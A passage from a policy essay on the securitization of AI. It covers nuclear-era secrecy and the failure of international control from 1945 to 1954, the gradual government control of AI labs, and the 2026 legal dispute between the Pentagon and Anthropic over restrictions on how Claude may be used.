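Hobson and Corry also doubt that anyone can simply replace the nation with humanity in the language of security, because that language developed around sovereign states and their enemies. A campaign to save humanity from AI could easily become a campaign against whichever country refused to join. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, is more hopeful that nuclear policy can protect both the nation and humanity. National security policy is supposed to ensure a nation's survival, so it fails if it ends in nuclear war. Lewis-Jones recommends better relations between the great powers and a move towards "common security". The survival argument gives nationalists a reason to cooperate,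 provided they already believe the danger is real.

### How a dangerous technology becomes permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears by examining why states adopted nuclear weapons and why they still have them. It gives two reasons.

When scientists invented the atomic bomb, political leaders did not agree that it threatened humanity. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had built their armed forces and alliances around the bomb, and it had become hard to give up. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people understand it least.

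The other reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but far worse. Many people believe deterrence has prevented such wars. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing in any year. A president with a four-year term faces a risk of about 4% and enjoys the benefits in the meantime. Over a century the risk is about 63%. Each government can therefore find it reasonable to keep the weapons, although keeping them forever will almost certainly end in catastrophe. Most of the expected harm falls on other countries and on people not yet born.

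Surveys suggest that ordinary people do not reason in this calculating way. Many Americans and Russians have thought it fairly likely that a nuclear war would kill them, but few named it among their country's biggest problems. They seem to have regarded it as distant and beyond their control.

The article suggests that AI may follow the same pattern. Each step a company or government takes in developing AI brings a large gain and what looks like a small additional risk. The comparison fails if the world is safe once researchers have learned to control superintelligent systems. It holds better if people have to maintain control indefinitely, with each new system presenting a new chance of failure.

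This argument gives critics of the security framing a reason to object early, because a government that organises its armed forces around AI will find it hard to change course later. But it also weakens their case, because it implies that companies that want profits and voters who discount distant risks could make a dangerous technology permanent without any spy scare.

### Who gains from predicting securitization

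Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American belief in an AI race with China to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and people in American technology and defence immediately took notice. People who warned about stolen model weights in 2024 could have strengthened that belief, but they did not create it.

Predictions of securitization can also help bring it about. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht argued in early 2025 that many people were treating a takeover of AI by the national security establishment as inevitable on thin evidence. When prominent people say that securitization is coming, policy organisations adapt their proposals to it and funders pay for work on it. Officials then hear about little else, and policy experts move from debating whether to securitize AI to debating how to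 do it.

Leicht thought that several groups had something to gain from such predictions. Established AI companies could use government contracts and expensive security requirements to keep out new competitors. Firms that sell AI to armed forces could attract investors. Safety advocates could offer Republicans, few of whom wanted to regulate a commercial product, a kind of safety policy they might accept. Others may have used "the government will step in" to mean that AI was about to become very powerful. These motives don't make a prediction false, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people who do not stand to benefit.

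At the time, there was little sign that the government had accepted the argument. Defence contracts for AI were small. When President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks, although OpenAI had stressed geopolitics. The essay had not won rapid acceptance at the top of government. By September 2026, however, three American security agencies were describing Chinese distillation as a threat to the country's technological leadership. Chinese models had improved by then and the companies had published evidence of distillation, so the agencies may have been responding to these events as much as to the framing.

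### Whether the wording changes minds

Experiments can separate the effect of words from the effect of events. Zhang and Dafoe ran one in a survey of Americans, published in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. GovAI is a research organisation that studies how societies should govern AI. All the participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some of them then read one of three short news articles:

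- An official of the National Security Council argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed for AI that would benefit all people.

The participants then rated their agreement with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

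The nationalist article and the appeal to common humanity made little difference to the answers. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing support for military investment by 27%, according to GovAI, though the write-up does not make clear what that is a percentage of. The warning did not clearly increase support for cooperation.

This is weak evidence against the idea that a nationalist message easily wins people over. Even the participants who saw no article had already read about an arms race, which may have left the nationalist article with little to add. None of the articles mentioned theft, and reading one short article is very different from hearing the same argument for years.

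The answers also fit poorly with the idea of a contest between two stories. On average, participants weakly agreed with both policies, and the correlation between the answers was only −0.05, so a person's view of military investment barely predicted their view of cooperation. Many Americans did not see the two policies as conflicting, though Sears may be right that they conflict in practice. Participants who read Musk's warning were more likely to treat the policies as alternatives.

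The experiment in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* tested whether messages about the Chinese threat in general bring Americans together. It found no statistically significant fall in hostility between Democrats and Republicans on any of four measures. Arnold's hope that a national security argument would win over defence-minded lawmakers could still be right, because politicians who dislike each other can vote for the same bill. But the result does not support the broader idea that fear of China will take AI safety out of party politics.

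Polls measure public opinion but don't explain how it formed. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, though many were unsure. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes public opinion as broadly in line with the White House's framing of AI as a race. Support for American leadership was higher among people who said they were more familiar with AI, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex and education. If officials who work on AI resemble those respondents, they may be more receptive to the national framing than the average voter. But people can want their country to lead an industry without accepting secrecy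 or emergency powers.

### What governments mean by safety

Government documents are another place to look for acceptance, since they come from the people who can grant such powers. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a fifteen-word window through each text, recorded which terms appeared in it together, and scored each pair. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they appear only together.

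| | Word most closely associated with "safety" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.517 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.383 |
| China | Stability | 0.242 |

Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials as an engineered system whose failures they must manage, and Chinese officials as part of the social order that the state must keep stable. Guo and Zhang think these differences explain failures of coordination better than rivalry does. If they are right, the great powers Sears describes might fail to cooperate even when both sincerely want "AI safety".

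The American result is based on very little text. A word that occurs once appears in fifteen successive windows. In Guo and Zhang's data, "robustness" and "reliability", the next word on the American list, each appear in exactly fifteen, so each seems to occur only once in the whole American collection. By the same calculation, "stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts and "health" about 65 times in the European ones, which makes the European result by far the best supported.

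The choice of documents also affects whether a country appears to have securitized AI. The collection includes President Biden's 2023 executive order, which emphasizes regulation, but starts too late to include the commission report that mentioned China hundreds of times. The most prominent American terms concern risk, rights, privacy, education and employment, and none refer to China or the armed forces. Anyone who read only these texts might conclude that the United States had not securitized AI. One part of a government can accept the framing of AI as a national threat while another keeps writing rules for employers and banks.

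The central term in the Chinese documents is *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". Guo and Zhang found that it was the only term to link technical words such as "model" and "data" directly with political ones such as "society" and "governance". A Chinese official who wanted to keep accident prevention apart from national defence would have to explain which kind of *anquan* was meant, whereas an American official can use a different word for each.

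## What spy fears did to the control of atomic energy, 1945–1954

The United States has already experienced something close to what critics of the security framing fear. In the nine years after Hiroshima, physicists warned that a new technology endangered everyone, newspapers reported that a rival had stolen its secrets, Congress passed an unusually severe secrecy law, and talks on international control collapsed. Sears classified those talks as a failure of macrosecuritization. The events roughly followed the order critics would predict, but several also had causes unrelated to spying.

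### The plan for international control

Before the bomb was used, some physicists already wanted to share control of it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could lead to an arms race.

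By the end of 1945 international control was official American policy, at least in principle. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, and he came to favor cooperation when it did not. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Byrnes then set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, led the consultants who wrote most of its report.

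The Acheson–Lilienthal report, completed in March 1946, held that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could operate their own power stations with fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless in a weapon. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases, and would keep making bombs until the authority existed.

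The plan had technical and political gaps. Nobody knew how to treat fuel so that a determined government could not reverse the process, and the consultants admitted that their method was not foolproof. They also left open whether the UN would destroy the existing bombs or keep them. But Zaidi and Dafoe found every indication that the plan's drafters believed it could work.

### The news from Canada

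In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, left the embassy with more than a hundred documents about Soviet spying in Canada, Britain and the United States. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wrote to President Truman within days. According to CrimeReads, Hoover reported Gouzenko's claim that Stalin had made information about the bomb "the Number One Project of Soviet espionage".

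The public heard nothing about it until February 1946, when the story reached the press and Canadian police arrested about twenty people. The delay helps separate the effect of spying from the effect of public alarm about it. By then Truman had known for five months that the Soviet Union was trying to steal the bomb, and in that time his government had committed itself to international control and negotiated with Stalin in Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe write that once the news was out, public and elite support for international control fell sharply, as did support for civilian control of atomic energy at home. Truman, who followed public opinion, stopped backing civilian control. Even some scientists grew quieter about international control as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge, where the government enriched uranium.

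The source of the leak may have been General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Groves stood to gain from the publicity, because he wanted the armed forces to keep a large role in atomic energy and the reports strengthened the bill that would have given them one. Other historians suspect Hoover or someone in the Justice Department. The threat was real, although Groves himself later played down the importance of the spying.

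News of the spy ring came amid other bad news about the Soviet Union. In the same few weeks, the Soviet Union missed a deadline in Iran, Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech, and the American diplomat George Kennan sent Washington his "Long Telegram" arguing that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. Even before this news, in polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long.

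### From "dissemination" to "control"

When the spy story broke, Congress was already considering two bills on who should run atomic energy at home. The one that became law changed considerably before it passed.

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A part-time commission, with an administrator who could be a serving officer | Five full-time commissioners, none of them serving officers | Five full-time civilians, advised by a military liaison committee |
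| Information | Strict secrecy, with up to ten years in prison for breaches | Basic science free, related technical information restricted | Nearly all atomic information restricted until the commission releases it |

War Department lawyers drafted the May–Johnson bill months before the public heard of Gouzenko, so the military's wish for secrecy did not depend on a spy scare. Scientists campaigned against the bill and it stalled. Senator Brien McMahon's alternative was much closer to what the scientists wanted.

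After the news from Canada, McMahon held a closed session with Hoover, Byrnes and Groves. Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had given Soviet agents information about the Manhattan Project. Conservative members then toughened the bill. They changed the title of the section "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and added a new legal category, restricted data. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power.

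*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the rules, explains two ways in which restricted data was unusual. A document ordinarily becomes secret only when an official decides it should be, but atomic information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and officials could only decide to release it. This doctrine was later called "born classified". The law also applied to people who had never worked for the government, so a physicist with no clearance could commit a crime by telling a colleague about a discovery made at home. In 1950 the new Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

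The same history describes these powers as going beyond any controls on information that Congress imposed before or since. It attributes them only partly to the spy news. Legislators already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, and the news from Canada added to their doubts. They also struggled to separate basic science from practical technique. One witness told the Senate in January 1946, weeks before the story broke, that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion".

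Congress had also heard that secrecy could slow research and endanger workers. In December 1945 Leo Szilard testified about compartmentalization, the practice of telling each person only what their own job required. He said it had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could separate enough uranium for a bomb, and he thought that without it the bomb might have been ready before the invasion of Europe. Harold Urey, another scientist, said that workers at Oak Ridge had learned of the danger of an accidental chain reaction only because a visitor from Los Alamos happened to mention it. Later measurements suggested that their equipment would have been safe anyway, but nobody could have relied on that at the time.

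The military gained less from the scare than the advocates of secrecy did. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists weak security, too few soldiers and civilian custody of the bombs among Groves's objections to McMahon's bill. Of these, Congress moved far in his direction only on security. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in June, the House passed it by 265 votes to 79 in July, and civilians took over the whole enterprise from the Army. A government can evidently accept extreme secrecy without military command, which is a reason to treat the two as separate predictions for AI.

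Britain lost its access to American research, although its scientists had helped to build the bomb. Roosevelt had agreed with Churchill during the war to keep sharing atomic technology, but the Senate never saw the agreements. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that if the Senate had seen them, there would have been no such Act. It can't have helped Britain's case that Nunn May was British, but if McMahon was right, the secrecy of the wartime agreements did more harm. Britain restarted its own programme after Hiroshima, tested a bomb in October 1952, and regained access to American research in 1958.

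### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan for international control at the United Nations. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the delegates, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He framed the issue as a threat to all humanity, but his plan, adapted from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, protected American interests more than the original had.

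Baruch wanted no country to be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules, and the punishment could include atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would thus reveal secrets at the start, while the United States would give up little until later and could withdraw without losing much. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries first destroy their atomic bombs, within three months of a treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any. Each government would then punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. In the final vote that December, ten members of the UN commission supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

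Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and the Soviet Union also hoped to learn about the American programme. Stalin seems never to have seriously considered international control. These causes did not depend on the spy scandal in Ottawa.

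Secrecy did more to weaken American interest in a deal. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a worse one because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. That expectation came largely from Groves, who usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He believed that the United States and its allies could corner the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that they controlled 97% of output. But he treated the effort as a state secret, so few people could question the forecast based on it. Bush, Conant and Szilard expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but wartime secrecy rules had kept them from arguing the point.

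The armed forces were hardly better informed about their own weapons. In January 1946, military planners planned an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

The atomic negotiations are evidence against Anthropic's claim that talks with a rival go best when America has a large lead. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and its negotiators saw that lead as a reason not to compromise. A single negotiation with Stalin can't settle the matter, but it is a better test than most because no AI company is likely ever to have so complete a lead.

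### Klaus Fuchs and the value of stolen time

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, surprising most American intelligence officers. Five months later Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to the Manhattan Project with the British mission, confessed to spying. *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*, a newspaper report from February 1950, quotes McMahon's summary of what Hoover had told Congress behind closed doors. Hoover said that Fuchs had worked on the bomb in the United States from 1943 to 1946 and had passed on highly secret information, and that the atomic project had not told him about Fuchs at the time. If so, the project's secrecy had kept information even from the agency responsible for catching spies.

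Fuchs described the design of the plutonium bomb in enough detail that the Soviet Union's first device was close to a copy. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Without it, the first Soviet test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951, still far earlier than Groves had predicted. The Soviet Union had capable physicists, and the basic science was already public. Many Americans nevertheless imagined a single "atomic secret" that would let anyone build a bomb. Scientists spent much of the late 1940s explaining that factories, materials and expertise mattered more than any secret.

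One or two years is about the lead Aschenbrenner thought a careful developer of superintelligence would need. The United States had a four-year monopoly despite the spying. It spent some of that time on a serious proposal for international control, but it never paused its own programme. Its arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

Fuchs had stolen from one of the most heavily guarded projects in history. Compartmentalization could limit what a spy learned, but it could not stop a trusted physicist whose job was to design the bomb. The 1946 law came too late to protect the secrets he had passed on before then.

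### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

Scientists who favoured cooperation came under suspicion well before the Fuchs case. In early 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for publishing an open letter that urged Stalin to speak directly to the American people. That March the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon, a physicist who ran a government laboratory, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security".

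Oppenheimer's standing with Truman had collapsed earlier, for a different reason. In October 1945 he told the president that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policymaking, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. But Oppenheimer still had influence at the Atomic Energy Commission, where he chaired the main committee of scientific advisers from 1947. In 1949 that committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman rejected this advice in January 1950, after a debate confined almost entirely to people with clearances. He announced the decision days before the public heard of Fuchs, and the Soviet test is a more likely explanation for it.

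In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, citing his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case the following spring. Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under his reading of the Atomic Energy Act. The board concluded that Oppenheimer was loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. On June 29, 1954, the commissioners agreed by four to one. The majority said they were judging his character and associations rather than his advice, but other advisers had still seen him lose his access after giving unwelcome advice. In 2022 the Energy Department vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

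Two months after the ruling that excluded the best-known atomic scientist from secret work, Congress relaxed the law on atomic secrecy. Companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. Under the Act of 1946, the Commission could release restricted data only if doing so would not harm national security. Under the new Act of August 1954, it could release data that posed no "undue risk", a much easier test.

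### How much the spy fears changed

On one reading, fear of spies in these years helped to close off cooperation and push cautious scientists aside. The best evidence is that Truman learned of the spy ring five months before the public did, and that McMahon's bill was changed after the public found out. The information rules became much harsher after the closed hearing, and people with access to secrets gained power over those without it.

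On the other reading, the fears were reasonable and made little difference to the outcome. Nunn May and Fuchs were spies, and civilians kept control of the bomb. The most generous American plan for sharing atomic technology came out in March 1946, a month after the spy story broke, so the story had not ruled out such a plan. No change of mood in Washington could have won Stalin's agreement. Oppenheimer himself had given up by mid-1947, when he asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

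The two readings mostly address different outcomes, and each is stronger for the outcome it addresses. Spy fears very probably made the secrecy law harsher. They probably also weakened support for international control, though Soviet conduct in Iran and elsewhere was weakening it too. They are unlikely to have decided the fate of the Baruch Plan, but historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so new evidence from Moscow could change this judgment. Suspicion of the scientists began with Bohr in 1944, but the clearance system created by the Act gave it much more force.

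Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is in a sense one observation, and that a single large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore learn more from how people formed beliefs and made decisions than from the failure itself. A good example is Groves's unchallenged forecast, which came from secrecy rather than from the spy scare. A company or government that hides its AI research could make the same mistake about a rival.

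### Where AI differs from the bomb

Governments paid for and controlled nearly all early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI and sell it to the public. In 1946 Congress could classify a whole field because hardly anyone outside the government was working in it. Companies that wanted to sell nuclear power helped get the rules loosened within eight years. AI already has an industry and customers, so any attempt to declare the whole subject secret would meet commercial resistance immediately. Narrower controls on the most capable models would be easier to impose.

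Stolen model weights are also more useful than a stolen bomb design. Fuchs could tell the Soviet Union how to build a bomb, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and train thousands of workers, whereas a thief with a model's weights needs only chips. Stealing weights could therefore save a rival more time than Fuchs did, which strengthens the case for guarding them. The 1946 law dealt with what physicists knew, so it is a better guide to the drawbacks of protecting research secrets than to those of protecting weights.

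The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years, while Chinese AI companies are already close behind American ones. Baruch's advisers assumed that the United States would dominate for decades without an agreement, but American officials can hardly assume that about AI. That could make them keener to negotiate, or make every month of delay look dangerous.

Several other differences on Zaidi and Dafoe's list suggest that AI will be harder to control than the bomb was. Everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, whereas the danger of an AI accident is still partly theoretical. Foreign governments can detect a nuclear test from a distance much more easily than the training of a model. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which a government would feel it had enough AI. In 2021, before the United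 States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, Zaidi and Dafoe also saw some reasons for hope. They thought that today's great powers know far more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and that their interests are less completely opposed.

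## From protecting labs to government and military control

Private companies own the leading AI models, but a government can gain control of them in many small steps without buying a company. Critics of the security framing fear that guarding labs against spies is an early step toward military control.

### The steps from guarding a lab to directing it

The June 2026 Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides this path into stages. The government first makes labs visible to it through reporting duties, safety evaluations and security requirements. It then sets conditions on what they do, for example by limiting who may use a model or claiming a say over releases. Later it draws the labs into its own operations through classified development, secure sites and defence contracts that they come to depend on. It would seriously consider taking them over only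 if all of this failed, or after a crisis.

Soft nationalization means growing government control over a lab's releases, access and priorities while the lab stays privately owned. Formal nationalization would also transfer ownership. The Cairo Review judged that soft nationalization was already under way in the United States and that formal nationalization was not close. A takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, antitrust and the Constitution, and the government can get most of what it wants without one. Labs are more likely to become like defence contractors, which are private companies with security clearances and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis.

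| Step | What the government gains | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Knowledge of what labs are building | President Biden's 2023 order made developers of powerful models share safety-test results |
| Security requirements | Influence over machines, buildings and staff | California makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights |
| Pre-release access | Time to test a model before others use it | President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, which is voluntary |
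| A say over releases | Power to delay or withdraw a model | The export-control directive of June 12, 2026 |
| Classified work | Models adapted to military and intelligence needs | Claude Gov, in use since March 2025 |
| Ownership | A share of profits, and perhaps votes | A stake in the chipmaker Intel, and talk of stakes in AI labs |

The steps need not come in this order. Claude Gov was in use more than a year before the government set up a formal scheme for pre-release testing of models. Governments can also reverse a step. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended its reporting requirements.

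Protecting labs could plausibly lead to the government directing their work, since the strongest protection would probably need help from national security agencies. An agency that vets a lab's employees decides who may work there, as Oppenheimer found, and an agency that supplies secure buildings can attach conditions to their use. A company that depended on both would find it harder to refuse government requests. But there is little evidence of this in AI so far. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, and it still turned down the Pentagon's most important request.

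The Cairo Review named four things that could push Washington towards much tighter control:

- a model with clearly dangerous abilities, especially if its own developer thinks a general release would be unsafe
- a major advance that officials learn about too late
- armed forces that cannot do without a company's models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough

The theft of an American model is not on the list, though it could easily produce a shock from abroad.

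Chinese labs also have some independence from the state. Beijing can already steer them through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to seize them. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who make the labs valuable. The Cairo Review concluded that China is further from formal nationalization than many Americans assume, although its government steers AI companies more than the American government does. Americans who justify a state project by saying that China already has one are therefore probably mistaken about what China has done.

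### Calls for a national project

In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that the process would end in "The Project", some form of government AGI programme that the United States would have by 2027 or 2028. He expected the labs and the big cloud-computing companies to join a venture with the government more or less voluntarily, rather than be seized, and to deal with the Pentagon somewhat as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. This arrangement would be close to the most extreme form of soft nationalization.

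Besides theft, he had reasons that would apply even if China had no spies. He thought it absurd to let a start-up develop a technology that might decide wars, and he worried that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government.

In November 2024 the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. No official body had publicly gone that far before. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules. These measures were meant to help the US reach AGI first, and none of them would make a model harder to steal. The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, but Congress had created the commission to study the threat from China, so it probably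 would have thought in those terms without the essay.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, examined the merits of such a plan in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, also from late 2024. A merger would end the race among American labs that would otherwise make it hard for any of them to use a lead to work on safety. It would also leave fewer places to guard. If five labs had equally valuable models and each ran an independent 10% risk of theft in a given year, the chance of a thief getting at least one model would be about 41%, so a merged project would be safer even if its own risk were 30%.

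But a merged project would be a more tempting target, and foreign intelligence services could concentrate all their efforts on it. China might respond to an openly national project by starting its own. Davidson and Hadshar thought the effects on racing and security were both uncertain, and decided against a single project because it would concentrate power. If one organisation controlled the only advanced AI in the West, no rival lab could act as a check on how it used that AI. This objection grows stronger as AI becomes more capable, which is also when Aschenbrenner thought the project would be most necessary.

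### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of their dispute with Anthropic, Claude's maker, and consists mostly of undisputed facts. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

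That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted similar terms from four leading labs, including for weapons development and battlefield operations. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing laws were not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

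On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were "understandable" but gave them three days to accept his terms. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

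Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. A lab that refuses a military use can keep its own model out of it, but it can't prevent the use if a competitor is willing to supply a model.

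Congress passed the supply-chain law in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) reported that officials had previously applied the label only to companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published an open letter to Congress objecting that the law was meant for companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow".

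The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also cited the company's press statements as a sign of hostility. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to its models once they were on military systems, the government argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

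Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and misapplied the law. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics of the government.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a 2018 supply-chain law, which Anthropic had to challenge in a different court. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld it 2–1 on September 25. The majority found that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic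 as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not that kind of risk. Lin's ruling remained in effect, so the other designation was still void. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the court had not ruled on that request.

In securitization theory's terms, the judges were an audience for the government's claim that a threat required unusual powers. One court rejected the claim and the other largely deferred to it. The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The government conceded before Lin that every leading AI model is a black box in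 that sense. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company it stopped trusting.

In this dispute, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who decides how a military customer may use a model. Fear of theft played no visible part. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic its clearance and had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before the dispute. The dispute would probably have happened even if nobody had warned of Chinese spies, because the Pentagon had come to rely on Claude and disliked the conditions on its use.

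The episode does support the critics in another way, by showing that powers Congress creates against foreign infiltration can be turned on an American company that disagrees with the president. But this power dates from 2010, long before anyone argued about model weights. A new law to protect AI labs from spies would carry the same danger, which is a good reason to define narrowly whom it may be used against.

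### What soldiers and spies use the models for

Until early 2026, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Two weeks after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, American forces were still using its products in operations in Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month to start moving off them (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

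The government soon wanted more from the company it had banned. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public and gave it to selected partners. Within weeks, news organisations reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. By June, reports cited by The Cairo Review suggested that the agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later attacks. Anthropic had also placed some of its engineers inside the NSA to help.

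Anthropic had never objected to this kind of work. Its two bans covered a small part of military and intelligence work, and it was willing to help with most of the rest. A company can therefore join the national security apparatus voluntarily and still clash with it over particular uses. The integration also came well before the government had any formal role in judging whether new models were safe to release.

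### The June executive order

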